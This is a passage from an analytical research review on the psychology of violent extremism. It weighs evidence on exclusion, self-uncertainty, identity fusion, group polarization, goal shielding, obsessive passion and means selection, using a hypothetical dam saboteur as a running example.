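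The experiment also doesn't isolate the wish to belong. The excluded men reported less control, self-esteem and meaning as well as less belonging, and belonging differed least between the groups. None of the men played with partners who had Moroccan names and faces. Someone who never gets the ball from Dani, Jose and Javi may feel lonely, or may take it as evidence of how Spaniards treat Moroccans. The second reaction doesn't require any wish for their company. An earlier experiment by Schaafsma and Williams (2012) makes the matter less clear, because exclusion led religious participants to endorse more fundamentalist beliefs only when members of their own religion had excluded them.

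Surveys outside the laboratory can't settle whether exclusion or extremism comes first. *Regaining power* found that feelings of exclusion were associated with radical intentions among critics of COVID-19 restrictions. But people also avoid extremists. In *Extremism Leads to Ostracism*, participants rated 40 members of activist groups and were more willing to ostracize those whose groups took extreme action, especially when the cause was good. Wood and Hales pooled 73 estimates of the link between extremism and the need for connection with others and found a correlation of −0.06, which was not statistically significant. However, this figure also mixes how connected people felt with how much they wanted connection.

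Exclusion, as Williams describes it, fails the removal test because it would not hurt an agent with no wish for acceptance. Other Cyberball experiments give good evidence that the human reaction isn't a calculation of lost advantages. Exclusion hurts people even when they know a computer is doing it, when they despise the group excluding them, and when being included costs them money. In that last case, an agent that cared only about money would prefer to be left out.

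Exclusion can still deprive a person of help with his goal. Suppose the man who wants above all to stop a dam loses his place in a residents' association. He doesn't miss the members' company, but he loses the help of their lawyer, and he may now join saboteurs because they have boats and explosives. He would choose a group by how much it could help him stop the dam, whereas a lonely man might join the first group that was kind to him.

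In one experiment, the psychologist Michaela Pfundmair found that excluded people were more willing to damage property for animal rights, and that a reduced sense of control statistically accounted for the effect. The participants had lost only their place in a video call, which an agent that wanted control as a means would have had little reason to care about. So although control is useful for almost any goal, the experiment seems to give only weak support for a version of the mechanism that doesn't depend on belonging.

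### Doubt about who one is

According to the psychologist Michael Hogg's uncertainty-identity theory, people join groups partly to find out who they are. *Psychological Mechanisms Involved in Radicalization and Extremism* describes how people try to become less unsure about their lives, their future and their identity. They think of a group in terms of a prototype, the set of attributes, beliefs and behaviors that define its members. By identifying with the group, they can adopt the prototype as a description of themselves and as a set of rules for how to act and what to expect from others.

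Groups with strict boundaries, uniform opinions and a clear hierarchy have a more precise prototype than loosely organized groups do, so they should appeal more to people with severe or lasting doubts about themselves. Psychologists call such groups "entitative", because they look like a single entity. *Mobilising Extremism in Times of Change* used Hogg's account to analyze what the British far right posted online during the pandemic. Such an analysis can find features that the theory predicts will attract uncertain people, but it can't show that uncertain people joined because of them.

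The statistical evidence is mixed. *Self-uncertainty and group identification*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 4,657 participants, found that the strength of the link depended on how researchers defined uncertainty. The strongest correlation was −0.26, for uncertainty about one's social identity, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in identification. People with more of this kind of doubt identified less with their group, although the theory mainly predicts that uncertain people identify more. A likely explanation is that a group can't settle who people are if they doubt what it stands for or whether they belong to it. That fits the theory's emphasis on clear prototypes, but it means that some kinds of self-doubt push people away from groups.

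Hales's thesis also tested whether exclusion attracts people to extreme groups by making them unsure of themselves. If it does, the participants who became more unsure should also have become more interested in the group. Ostracism increased self-uncertainty, but the increase didn't explain participants' interest. A single experiment can miss a modest effect of this kind, so the result weakens the case for a link between the two mechanisms but doesn't refute either.

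Doubt about oneself is different from doubt about facts, such as whether a protest will succeed. *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* also separates the discomfort of doubt from a lack of information, and points out that in psychological theories of fanaticism, uncertainty matters only if people feel it. The discomfort need not be about the self. *The Role of Uncertainty Mindsets in Shaping Diversity Attitudes* describes a more general process in which uncertainty makes people anxious, anxiety makes them want closure and order, and they fall back on stereotypes. Someone worried about losing a job could go through all of these steps without wondering who they are.

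Hogg's mechanism depends on a need that an agent with a dominant goal might not have. The man who wants to stop the dam already knows what to do with his life, so he has little use for a prototype that would tell him. In people, self-doubt more plausibly comes before the dominant goal, because a group that gives them an identity often gives them a cause too. The mechanism would then help explain how people acquire such a goal more than what they do afterwards.

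Doubt about facts passes the removal test because any agent that doesn't know everything has it. The man may not know whether a lawsuit or an explosion is more likely to stop the dam. A strict group with a confident plan could attract him for that reason, and from outside he would look like a recruit in search of an identity. But he would also listen to an engineer from the dam company if he thought the engineer was honest. He would leave if he learned that the plan could not work, whereas someone who had joined to settle who he was would still have a reason to stay.

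### Feeling at one with the group

Identity fusion is a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues developed the theory to explain attacks such as those of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid train bombings of 2004. In one common measure, people choose from pictures in which a circle representing themselves and a circle representing the group overlap to different degrees.

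The older theory of social identity holds instead that people act for a group by setting aside what is particular to them and thinking of themselves as interchangeable members. Fused people keep their personal identity and put it to work for the group, and they also feel tied to other members as individuals. The founders of identity fusion theory tested this by reminding participants of either their personal identity or their group identity. Among fused people, both reminders increased extreme behavior on behalf of the group to the same extent. Among other people, the reminder of their personal identity had no significant effect.

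*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 estimates from 90 studies, with 36,880 participants in nine countries. Fusion was strongly associated with extreme support for the group, but the strength of the association varied greatly between studies. It was strongest for extreme collective action, such as joining violent protests, followed by willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices for the group, and then by hostility to outsiders. Fusion was a better predictor than ordinary identification with a group, though the researchers, some of whom had developed the theory, reported some evidence that this advantage appeared mainly in published studies.

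Many studies ask people how far they agree that they would die for their country, or whether they would sacrifice themselves in an imaginary accident to save other members of their group, but almost anyone can say they would. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* surveyed campaigners at demonstrations and found that more than 70 percent were fused with their group, compared with 41 percent in Swann's original study. The fused campaigners were more willing to fight and die in hypothetical situations, but what they were actually doing was demonstrating and arguing with passers-by. If fusion usually led to violence, there would have been far more violence over Brexit.

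Varmann and colleagues describe studies in which foreign fighters were more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. This links fusion to actual behavior, but it doesn't show that fusion came first. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* presents a mathematical model in which costly help for a group can evolve if people cooperate based on shared experiences. In samples that included military veterans, football fans and martial artists, shared painful experiences were associated with fusion, and fusion with willingness to sacrifice oneself. Fighters may therefore have become fused with their comrades during battle, after enlisting for some other reason.

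Fusion is also not necessary for people to say they are willing to use violence. In the Barcelona survey, only 9 percent of the men whom Pretus and colleagues selected as vulnerable to recruitment were fused with the mujahideen, compared with 3 percent of the others.

The result of the removal test depends on how the feeling of oneness leads to sacrifice. Someone might risk death for a group because they can't bear to lose their tie to it. The need for that tie is social, and without it they would not make the sacrifice. Someone else might risk death because they care what happens to the group, as a parent cares about a child whether or not the child loves them back. The group's welfare is then their dominant goal, and an agent that ranked a group's survival above its own would make the same sacrifice without feeling at one with anyone.

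The existing evidence slightly favors the view that people make sacrifices out of concern for the group. Researchers measured how fused Spaniards were with their country before and after three damaging events, one of them a corruption scandal in the royal family. Fusion with the country declined on average, but people's ties to other Spaniards held up better, and so did their willingness to fight and die for the group. If people made sacrifices only to keep a satisfying tie, a weaker tie should have made them noticeably less willing. However, a royal scandal is a mild test because nobody rejected the participants. A better test would be whether fused members still make sacrifices for a group that has expelled them.

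Researchers have also extended the idea of fusion beyond groups. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* lists gun rights, democracy and honor among the things people can be fused with. *What Sustains Wars* describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons in which jihadists remained fused with both their group and their religion during their sentences, which averaged almost five years at the time of the study. Members of violent gangs became less fused with their gangs and with honor. The jihadists were willing to sacrifice more for their religion than for their group.

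*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* reports six online surveys in which fusion with a cause predicted support for fighting and dying for it better than sacred values or moral convictions did. The paper notes that the fusion scale may simply be the better instrument. If fusion with an idea has the same effect as fusion with people, a tie to people can't be essential. The scale may then measure how much someone cares about a thing, which is close to measuring whether they have a dominant goal.

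### Approval and information

Normative influence works through approval and informational influence works through trust in what others believe, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Kruglanski and colleagues cite evidence that people feel less guilt about a violent act when others support it than when people who matter to them question it. Support may relieve the fear of rejection, but it may also persuade people that the act was right.

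An agent that learns from others should give their agreement more weight if they reached their views independently. Suppose a recruit thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the police are about to arrest the whole movement, and that each comrade is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If five comrades each came to this conclusion separately and told him, their reports would raise the probability to about 78 percent. If all five were repeating the same speech, they would count as one report, which would raise it to only about 18 percent.

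A recruit who mistook the repeated speech for five separate reports would become far too confident, even if he disliked everyone in the room. This mistake is easy to make in an isolated group, whose members hear the same claims from the same sources and learn to dismiss outside information. An agent without social needs could make the same mistake, but could avoid it by finding out where each comrade had heard the news. That check would not help a recruit who agreed in order to be liked.

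An agent with one dominant goal and no wish to belong would value a group's approval only as a means, so it would stop repeating the group's slogans once it had the weapons it needed. Kruglanski and colleagues point out that membership can also become an end in itself, which makes people more willing to sacrifice for the group. This could not happen to such an agent.

### Separating the two in group discussion

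Group polarization, which McCauley and Moskalenko call extremity shift, is the best-known case in which psychologists have tried to separate these influences. The two explanations for it are persuasive arguments (members hear new reasons for the side they already favored) and social comparison (members don't want to support that side less strongly than the others do).

The explanations make different predictions when an experimenter controls what participants learn and who will see their answers.

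| What participants get | If arguments cause the shift | If comparison causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Others' arguments, without their positions | A shift | Little or no shift |
| Others' positions, without their arguments | Little or no shift | A shift |
| Arguments they already know | Little or no shift | A shift, if they also learn others' positions |
| Arguments and positions, with an anonymous answer | The same shift as in public | Probably a smaller shift |

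When people shift their views after learning only others' positions, the cause could still be informational influence, because positions are also information. The strict persuasive-arguments explanation counts only arguments as information, so an experiment that rules out new arguments doesn't rule out informational influence.

An experimenter could further separate the desire for information from the desire for approval by varying who holds the positions. A participant who wants information should follow well-informed people they dislike, while one who wants approval should follow popular people who know nothing about the subject. The experimenter could also reveal that a lottery had assigned the positions. An agent that only wanted to be right would then ignore the positions because they would carry no information.

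If participants' views still shift when they answer anonymously, they are not just performing for the group. But they may be responding to more than the evidence, because people may compare themselves with others in private and want to see themselves as braver or more devoted than average.

Polarization through arguments depends on neither a social need nor a dominant goal. A committee that only wants to estimate the cost of a bridge could polarize in the same way if its members mostly shared reasons for a high estimate. This process can lead to violence only if the arguments favor violence and the listener lacks good arguments against it.

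### Lone attackers and online audiences

Kruglanski and colleagues argue that a network isn't essential to radicalization, using Ted Kaczynski and Anders Breivik as their main examples. In their explanation, such people trust their own judgment and are secure enough in themselves to need little approval. The cases are therefore evidence that radicalization doesn't require relying on others' judgment or seeking their approval.

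These two cases are weaker evidence that people can radicalize without social needs. Someone with no comrades may still want recognition, and Kruglanski and colleagues treat the quest for significance as the motive for violent extremism in general. Both men wrote manifestos for the public. They may have wanted recognition, or they may have wanted only for the cause to succeed and needed other people to carry it on. Two cases are also too few to tell how common such people are.

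The internet makes it harder to tell which attackers lacked a network. Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that it served as a virtual network for more recent lone attackers in Israel, Europe and the United States, where they found messages about which goals matter and confirmation that violence is an acceptable way to pursue them. If so, some attackers who planned and acted alone were still influenced by a group. But if everything a person reads counts as a network, hardly anyone lacks one, and the claim that networks matter becomes almost impossible to test.

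What a person does online matters more than whether they are online. Someone who posts threats and receives praise gets both information and approval, while someone who silently reads justifications for violence gets only information, because nobody knows they are there. The silent reader may still imagine being praised after an attack, so approval could still play a part. But it would be hard to explain an attack by normative influence if the person read in secret, attacked anonymously and tried to ensure that nobody ever learned who was responsible. Online arguments could still have persuaded that person.

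## How a dominant goal suppresses competing goals

Humiliation, loneliness or a persuasive argument may explain why someone comes to put a cause first, but not why their other concerns then stop restraining them. A man who wants above all to stop a dam presumably still wants to stay alive, keep his job and see his son grow up. Kruglanski's explanation, which relies on laboratory research into goal shielding, is that the dominant goal takes attention away from the others.

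### How goal shielding works

A cue, such as a word, a place or the start of a task, first brings the committed goal to mind. While that goal is active, competing goals become harder to call to mind. A goal that doesn't come to mind can't count against any option, so the person chooses almost as if they didn't have it. They haven't decided that it matters less, and they might still rank it highly if asked.

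Experiments mostly test whether competing goals become harder to call to mind. A common method is the lexical decision task, in which a person sees strings of letters and presses one key for a real word and another for nonsense. People recognize a word faster when they already have its idea in mind. An experimenter can therefore show a word for one of a participant's goals, then a word for another goal, and compare the response time for the second word with the response time when it follows a neutral word. A slower response after the goal word suggests that the first goal has made the second harder to call to mind.

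*Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies in which activating a goal that people were committed to consistently made their alternative goals less accessible. The studies also found that this effect, called goal shielding, helped people pursue and reach the shielded goal, so it is not simply a defect.

Shah and colleagues found that an active goal inhibits alternatives more strongly when they serve the same overarching purpose, and less strongly when they help to achieve the active goal. Suppose a man's active goal is to sabotage a dam. A lawsuit serves the same purpose and could replace the sabotage, so it should fade from his mind more than his dinner plans do. Earning money for tools would help the sabotage, so he should keep thinking about that. Reaction times alone can't show whether these findings extend to real militants. If they do, peaceful campaigning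 for the same cause would be among the first things a committed saboteur stopped considering.

A dominant goal suppresses its closest alternatives most. *Continuous goal representations*, a paper on how people switch between goals, describes a similar pattern in visual attention. Things that resemble the current focus are the easiest to confuse with it, and several experiments have found that attention suppresses them more than less similar things. Goals may work the same way, although this is only an analogy.

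People suppress a goal less when it helps the dominant one, so shielding depends partly on which goals they believe are helpful. Two militants with the same dominant goal could therefore neglect different things. One who thinks he needs to be fit for an attack is likely to remain aware of his health, while one who sees no connection may forget it.

### Who shields more

People in these studies inhibited alternatives more if they were more committed to a goal, were more tenacious in pursuing goals generally, or had a high need for closure. Anxiety and depression also affected how much people inhibited alternatives. Roman (2018), in *Interpersonal Protection*, a dissertation that Shah supervised, explains that their effect depends on the kind of goal. Anxiety should make people inhibit alternatives when they are pursuing an obligation, whereas depression is more likely to do so when they are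 pursuing an ideal.

People are less likely to suppress goals they see as necessities than those they see as aspirations, according to *Internal security vs. external options*, a paper on employees who act unethically to benefit their company. A recruit might therefore stop thinking about becoming a musician well before he stopped thinking about feeding his children.

Humiliation might strengthen shielding, since it increased the need for closure in Webber and colleagues' experiments, and people with a greater need for closure tend to shield their goals more. But the second finding comes from separate experiments and compares different people, so something other than the need for closure may explain it. Even if humiliation does strengthen shielding, the social need would be only one way of strengthening it. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations* cites research in which acute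 stress also increased the inhibition of alternatives, and warns that a highly committed person in distress may not think of seeking help.

Reminders of other people can also strengthen shielding. Roman describes experiments by Shah in which seeing the names of parents or close friends activated goals that participants associated with those people and made participants better at inhibiting alternative goals. Roman's own studies of "goal defenders", people who help someone resist distractions, had less consistent results. Thinking of a goal defender made some participants report more self-control, but participants who were good at persisting with tasks became worse at resisting unhealthy food. Shielding can occur without such reminders, so it would not depend on a social need even if they reliably strengthened it.

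### Replications and a rival explanation

Köpetz found the same effect with eating and dieting in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (2007). When participants were highly committed to the goal of eating, a reminder of eating inhibited the goal of dieting, again measured by how long they took to recognize related words. They also considered more kinds of food, which matters for the choice of means. This supports the original finding but isn't fully independent of it, because Kruglanski supervised the work. In the Netherlands, Veling and van Knippenberg reported in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction* that forming an intention was enough to inhibit distracting stimuli.

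Several related findings have failed to replicate. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues twice repeated a famous experiment in which people did better on a demanding task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain", and neither attempt reproduced the effect. *Many Labs 5* describes an experiment with 98 participants in which words that suggested action or inaction changed how much people did afterwards. A German replication with 105 participants did not find the predicted pattern.

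These failures cast doubt on an assumption behind some goal-shielding experiments, that a few words can activate a goal. They don't refute goal shielding itself, because getting someone to put in more effort is harder than slowing their recognition of a word. A large replication of the 2002 studies, run by researchers with no stake in the theory, would be more convincing than further food experiments by the same group.

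Shah and colleagues give a motivational explanation for slow recognition, in which commitment to one goal inhibits the others. The slowing could instead result from memory retrieval, as McCulloch and colleagues (2008) propose in *Inhibition in goal systems*. When people repeatedly recall some items from a group, they often become worse at recalling related ones, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. In two experiments, repeatedly recalling one means to a goal inhibited competing means, and the effect depended on how the goals and means were related.

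The finding that commitment strengthens inhibition fits the motivational explanation, but it also fits the memory explanation, because committed people presumably think about their goal more often. A better test would have people repeatedly recall a goal they don't care about. If their other goals became as hard to bring to mind as those of committed people, then a dominant goal would suppress the rest only because people keep thinking about it. Constant repetition of slogans could then suppress other goals even in a group's lukewarm members.

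Both explanations pass the removal test, since neither requires a wish for respect or company. Only the memory explanation, however, requires a memory in which related items compete for recall. An agent that looked up its goals in a complete list would not have such a memory.

Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) argue in *Whither Inhibition?* that psychologists still disagree about what inhibition is after a century of debate, and that they should treat it as an outcome people can reach in several ways rather than a process that explains the outcome. That seems right for goal shielding, because the experiments are decent evidence that competing goals briefly become less accessible, but much weaker evidence about why.

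### Missing other signals

Shielding a goal from distractions can make people miss other important things, which matters for extremism. Goschke and Dreisbach (2008), in *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, give the example of someone who smells fire while preparing a talk. Shutting out every distraction could make them miss the smell, but constantly checking for trouble would make it hard to focus on the talk. Goschke and Dreisbach tested whether a particular kind of difficulty in the current task makes people miss more.

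Forty students in Dresden watched arrows appear on a screen. Each arrow pointed up, down, left or right, and appeared above, below or to either side of the center. Half the students pressed a key to report the arrow's direction, and the other half pressed a key to report its position. Both groups had to press the space bar instead whenever they noticed a rare signal, which was any arrow pointing down in some blocks of trials and any arrow below the center in others. Each student saw 36 of these signals among more than a thousand ordinary trials.

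An arrow's direction and location could agree or conflict. For example, an arrow at the top that points down suggests two different keys. Students missed the rare signal more often when the two conflicted. The effect was large for a laboratory task, since conflict accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in misses that the other factors in the design did not explain.

Conflicting arrows had a much larger effect when the signal was in the feature that the main task required students to ignore, for instance when a student who was reporting locations had to notice a direction. If these arrows were simply harder to process and left less attention for anything else, they should have affected responses to all the signals about equally. Goschke and Dreisbach conclude that conflict made the students shield the current task more strongly. They leave open whether the students stopped looking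 for the signal or whether seeing it no longer reminded them of what to do.

The students had no reason to care about arrows, and the task had nothing to do with their standing or friendships, so this is good evidence that shielding doesn't depend on a social need. The result doesn't show that people neglect their families for the same reason. The shielding lasted about as long as a single arrow, and the conflict was between two responses within one task, whereas a cause and a marriage are competing goals. If conflict between goals had the same effect, people would shield the cause most strongly just when they began to lose something important because of it.

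### Obsessive and harmonious passion

Research on passion deals with goals that people pursue for years. *Obsessive Passion* (Lalande, Vallerand and colleagues, 2015) defines a passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that people love, consider important and regard as part of who they are. People with a harmonious passion decide when to do the activity, and it fits with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel an uncontrollable urge to do it and neglect other things. Two guitarists may practice equally long hours, but only the obsessive one keeps brooding about the guitar when he can't play.

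Both guitarists care a great deal about music, so the difference between them illustrates that a strong commitment does not always crowd out everything else. In *When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder*, Bélanger, Lafrenière and colleagues (2013) linked the two kinds of passion to the suppression of alternative goals. Bélanger (2021) later applied the idea to political and religious causes in *The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession*. In his account, an obsessive commitment keeps clashing with family, education and work. The person handles the frustration by shielding the cause from these other goals, minimizing or forgetting them when they come up.

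Bélanger measures ideological obsession with a questionnaire and reports that people who score higher tend to support violence more. One item on the questionnaire is "my ideology is the only thing that I can think of". This nearly describes goal shielding, the suppression of competing goals, so any link between scores and suppressed goals is partly a result of the questionnaire's wording.

He also thinks that obsession suppresses moral concerns. In one of his studies, environmentalists watched the faces of people such as supporters of the oil industry gradually turn into statues or dolls, and pressed a key when a face no longer looked human. More obsessed participants pressed it sooner, and those who pressed it sooner were more supportive of violence. This is suggestive, but someone who disliked these people might also press the key early, even if their moral concerns were not suppressed.

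Unmet needs seem to matter more to how an obsession begins than to how it suppresses competing goals. Lalande and colleagues studied 648 people with passions for things like music, basketball and work. Both harmonious and obsessive passion were stronger in people whose activity satisfied their psychological needs. Only obsessive passion was also stronger in people whose needs went unsatisfied elsewhere, such as musicians who got little satisfaction from their jobs. The researchers infer that obsessive people use the activity to make up for what they lack in the rest of their lives. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who neglects work for music will probably find work less satisfying, although some of the four studies followed people over time.

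These needs were autonomy (feeling free to act as one chooses), competence (dealing effectively with one's surroundings) and relatedness (having close ties with others). Only relatedness is clearly a social need as this report uses the term. Lalande and colleagues combined all three into a single score in their study of musicians, so the result doesn't show whether loneliness matters more than, for example, a job that allows no decisions.

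Bélanger attributes ideological obsession mainly to a loss of significance, and compares it to addiction. He cites a study in which rats that lived alone in standard cages gave themselves more morphine than rats in a large enclosure with company and room to play. The enclosure differed from the cages in several ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of company. In another study, people who were obsessed with an activity spent a week adding new goals to it, for example by exercising with friends. Two weeks later they were less obsessed, apparently because more of their needs were satisfied. Bélanger notes that none of these people were obsessed with an ideology.

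Bélanger's account includes a second mechanism, ego-defensiveness, which depends on self-worth. Obsessed people stake their worth on the cause, so they take criticism of it as an attack on themselves. In one experiment, obsessed Muslims who read a speech in which the Pope quoted a hostile remark about Islam felt more hatred than those who did not read it. Those who felt more hatred were also more willing to support violent retaliation. An agent with a dominant goal but no concern for its own worth would not react this way, though it could still shield its goal. Bélanger thinks violent extremism requires both shielding and ego-defensiveness.

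### Large weights, strict priority and inhibition

A dominant goal can override an agent's other goals in at least three ways. The agent may give the dominant goal a very large weight but still compare gains with losses. It may instead give the goal strict priority, so that no loss to a lower goal can outweigh even the smallest gain to the dominant one. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Or the agent may inhibit its other goals and fail to take them into account.

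Weighing goals, giving one strict priority, and inhibiting the others lead to different behavior as the harm to another goal grows. Suppose the man who wants to stop the dam has a son with asthma, and the boy's attacks get worse as the campaign takes up more of his father's time. If the man weighs his goals, he may miss several medical appointments, but at some point the harm is too great and he goes home. If the dam has strict priority, he knows how ill the boy is and may be miserable about it, but he stays as long as leaving would set the campaign back at all. If he has inhibited his concern for his son, he stays because he hasn't noticed how bad the attacks have become.

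In a simple model of this comparison, let *g* be how much an action advances the dominant goal, *h* how much it harms another goal, and *w* the weight of the dominant goal relative to the other.

| Form of dominance | The agent acts if | What happens as the harm grows |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight | *w* × *g* > *h* | The agent stops once *h* reaches *w* × *g* |
| Strict priority | *g* > 0 | The agent continues, knowing the harm |
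| Inhibition | *w* × *g* > *s* × *h* | The agent continues until enough of the harm comes to mind |

Here *s* is the share of the harm that the agent takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). When *s* is 0, no amount of harm will stop the agent. When *s* is small but above 0, the agent behaves like one that takes all of the harm into account but has a larger weight, *w* divided by *s*. We can't tell these two agents apart by watching what they tolerate, but we can by reminding them of the harm. A neighbor who tells the father bluntly that his son is in hospital raises *s* and leaves *w* unchanged. If the father then rushes home, inhibition was at least part of the explanation, but if he says that he already knew, inhibition wasn't involved.

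In people, a dominant goal probably rarely inhibits competing goals completely. The students in Goschke and Dreisbach's experiment missed signals more often under conflict, but they didn't miss all of them. Inhibition may therefore only delay a change of course, though irreversible harm can occur during the delay.

People can also favor one goal without forgetting the other. In *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization*, Freund and Tomasik (2021) gave 185 adults four minutes per round to finish both a sorting task and a word puzzle, which was very difficult. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who concentrated on one task felt more conflict, were in a worse mood and felt less in control. In a second study, with instructions that put less stress on finishing both tasks, concentrating on one made no difference to how much conflict people felt. Freund and Tomasik also cite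 experiments in which people pursued two conflicting goals even though they would have earned more by concentrating on one. These goals meant little to the participants, so the results don't rule out shielding among strongly committed people. They do show that choosing one goal isn't evidence that a person has forgotten the other.

Sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material benefits, are the best human candidates for goals with strict priority over others. But people might also refuse because they give the value a very large, finite weight and the offer was too small. Raising the offer would help to distinguish these explanations, but experimenters can only raise it so far, so a refusal could still mean that the offer was too small.

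Sacred values also don't seem to take priority over everything. Ginges and Atran asked Palestinian students about a peace deal. The students expected it to get more support if it included an apology and recognition of a Palestinian state, but not if it included money. They may have thought that a concession on another matter of principle could make up for recognizing the Jewish state, but that money couldn't. Their refusal of money doesn't look like inhibition either, since they were considering the offer when they judged it.

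Strict priority, taken literally, would also make ordinary life impossible. Almost any spare hour or coin could advance a cause a little, so a person would never spend one on anything else unless it helped the cause. Most people with sacred values don't live like this. A woman who wouldn't sell her wedding ring at any price may leave it in a drawer for months. She treats the value more like a rule against a certain kind of exchange than like a goal she must promote at every opportunity. The brain scans from Barcelona give this reading some support, since the region that was more active for sacred values is linked to retrieving rules. A rule against selling something would explain why people refuse a compromise, but not why they would devote their lives to a campaign.

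None of these forms of dominance requires a social need. Weights and priorities only rank goals, whatever the goals are. Inhibition requires more than a ranking, because ranking a goal lower does not by itself make an agent lose track of it.

### Hungry flies and mating mice

Kruglanski and colleagues claim that one mechanism produces extremism in every species, from insects to humans. If so, the mechanism could hardly depend on a wish for respect. Their examples show that one motive can weaken another's influence, but it is less clear that they show goal shielding.

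In the model above, hungry fruit flies that accept bitter food behave as if *w* had gone up or *s* had gone down, and we can't tell which from their feeding. The change in their taste neurons suggests that less information about the danger gets through, which resembles inhibition. But researchers measure goal shielding in people by how easily a goal comes to mind, and these findings give no evidence that a fly has the goal of avoiding poison in mind and then loses it. A change of priority that depends on hunger is enough to explain the behavior, and it makes sense for an animal that might otherwise starve.

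The evidence from mice is closer to shielding. Many of the neurons that are active when male mice fight become less active when a female is present. Researchers also stimulated neurons that normally make a male attack, and found that it took much stronger stimulation to produce an attack during mating. This resistance disappeared after ejaculation. Because the researchers activated the neurons directly, the resistance must have come from something actively suppressing the attack, not merely from the mouse failing to notice a rival.

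Even so, a mouse can't mate and fight at the same time. Any animal needs a way to stop one action from interrupting another, and it can do this without losing a long-term concern for its safety. The mice are therefore evidence that a competing behavior is inhibited, while goal shielding in people is supposed to affect the competing goal itself. Mating also requires another animal, so hunger is a better example of a motive with no social element.

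Kruglanski also describes an experiment in which hunger and thirst stayed in balance, with neither suppressing the other. Researchers gave a hungry, thirsty animal a choice between plain water and water containing a tasteless source of calories. After trying both, it came to prefer the water with calories, which satisfied both needs.

He accepts that in simpler animals a goal usually dominates only briefly, until the animal has eaten or mated, and he thinks humans can sustain that dominance for years only with the help of thought and other people. The animal studies therefore provide little evidence about how a cause could suppress a person's other concerns for a decade. That persistence may well depend on social needs, even though a single episode of shielding does not.

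### Why limited agents shield their goals

A person can keep only a few things in mind at once. If every competing goal kept its full share of attention, people would struggle to finish anything that took longer than a few minutes. Shielding a goal from competing ones prevents this, which is presumably why Shah and colleagues found that it helped people reach their goals. But it also makes people miss some information that should have changed their decisions.

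An agent with unlimited attention and perfect memory wouldn't need to suppress competing goals. It could consider every goal each time it made a choice, and let the dominant one outweigh the others where they conflicted. Suppressing the others would only deprive it of information. It might have reason to protect its dominant goal from future change, but that is different from ignoring its other goals now.

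An ideal agent should therefore avoid risks that do nothing for its cause, but an agent with limited attention could be as careless as a human extremist even if it had no social needs. The ideal agent might still carry out a harmful act that advanced its dominant goal, and reminding it of the harm would make no difference because it would already have taken the harm into account.

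## How a dominant goal changes which means are acceptable

A man so set on stopping a dam that he no longer thinks about his son's asthma still has to decide how to stop it. He could sue the company, block the access road or blow up the excavators, and he probably knows that he would lose more by some of these than by others. A dominant goal can change his choice by making those losses matter less to him. How much it changes his choice depends on what else he wants and which means he thinks will work.

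Goal systems theory, which Kruglanski and his students use, classifies a means by its links to a person's goals. A multifinal means serves several goals. A job at an environmental law firm would be multifinal for this man, because it would pay his rent and help him fight the dam. A counterfinal means serves one goal and harms another. Blowing up an excavator would be counterfinal if it put him in prison. A unifinal means serves one goal and doesn't affect the others.

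### Several goals narrow the choice

People usually have several goals when they choose a means, and they look for one that serves them all. Few means do, so each additional goal tends to leave fewer to choose from. Someone who only wants transport can buy any car that runs, but each further requirement about price, safety or looks rules out more cars. Köpetz calls this the multifinality constraints effect and tested it in three studies.

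The first study involved 38 male students at a campus food court for lunch. Half listed three things they still had to do that day, and the other half listed three things they had already done. All then picked the foods they wanted from a list of 20, half of them easy to get at the food court and half hard to get. Students who had thought about unfinished tasks picked an average of 3.57 easy foods and 1.57 hard ones, while the others picked 4.44 and 4.16. Thinking about unfinished tasks therefore reduced the appeal of the hard foods much more than that of the easy ones, whereas a general loss of appetite should have reduced both by about the same share.

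In the second study, 104 students saw a list of 30 healthy activities, such as sleeping well, and reported which ones they were doing or planned to do. Before each activity, a computer flashed a word for 40 milliseconds, too briefly to read. For some students, these words related to a second goal, which shared many, some or none of its means with the goal of being healthy.

| Second goal | Healthy activities that also served it | Average number chosen |
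|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.46 |
| Being in shape | 29 of 30 | 22.21 |
| Doing well in school | 20 of 30 | 18.45 |
| Drinking alcohol | 0 of 30 | 21.46 |

Only the school goal clearly narrowed the choice. Almost everything healthy also keeps people in shape, so the goal of staying in shape ruled out very little. No healthy activity helps anyone drink, and Köpetz thinks the students with the drinking goal gave up looking for a compromise and suppressed that goal. They took 572 milliseconds to recognize words about alcohol after a word about health, compared with 552 after a neutral word.

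That difference is small and barely significant. Köpetz also concedes that drinking may be less of a goal in itself than fitness or good grades, and so may have been too weak to narrow the choice of means. The result also depends on the idea that words nobody could read changed what students said about their own habits. Other researchers have had trouble replicating priming effects of this general kind, so the food court study is more convincing.

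A goal narrows the choice of means only while it is unmet. *Multifinality in Implicit Choice* reports five experiments in which people tended to choose options that served a goal they had not been told to pursue. This preference disappeared once they had reached that goal in some other way. It was also absent when the options that served that goal undermined the one they had been told to pursue.

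People may not notice which goals are narrowing their choices. In a well-known experiment, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair they thought was best. They strongly favored the pairs on the right and explained the choice by quality. Köpetz suggests that they also wanted to finish, which would favor the right-hand pairs because shoppers had usually looked at those last. In a later experiment she describes, people preferred the right when they were under time pressure but not when the instructions stressed accuracy. A militant who has recently come to accept bombing may likewise be unable to say which concern used to rule it out.

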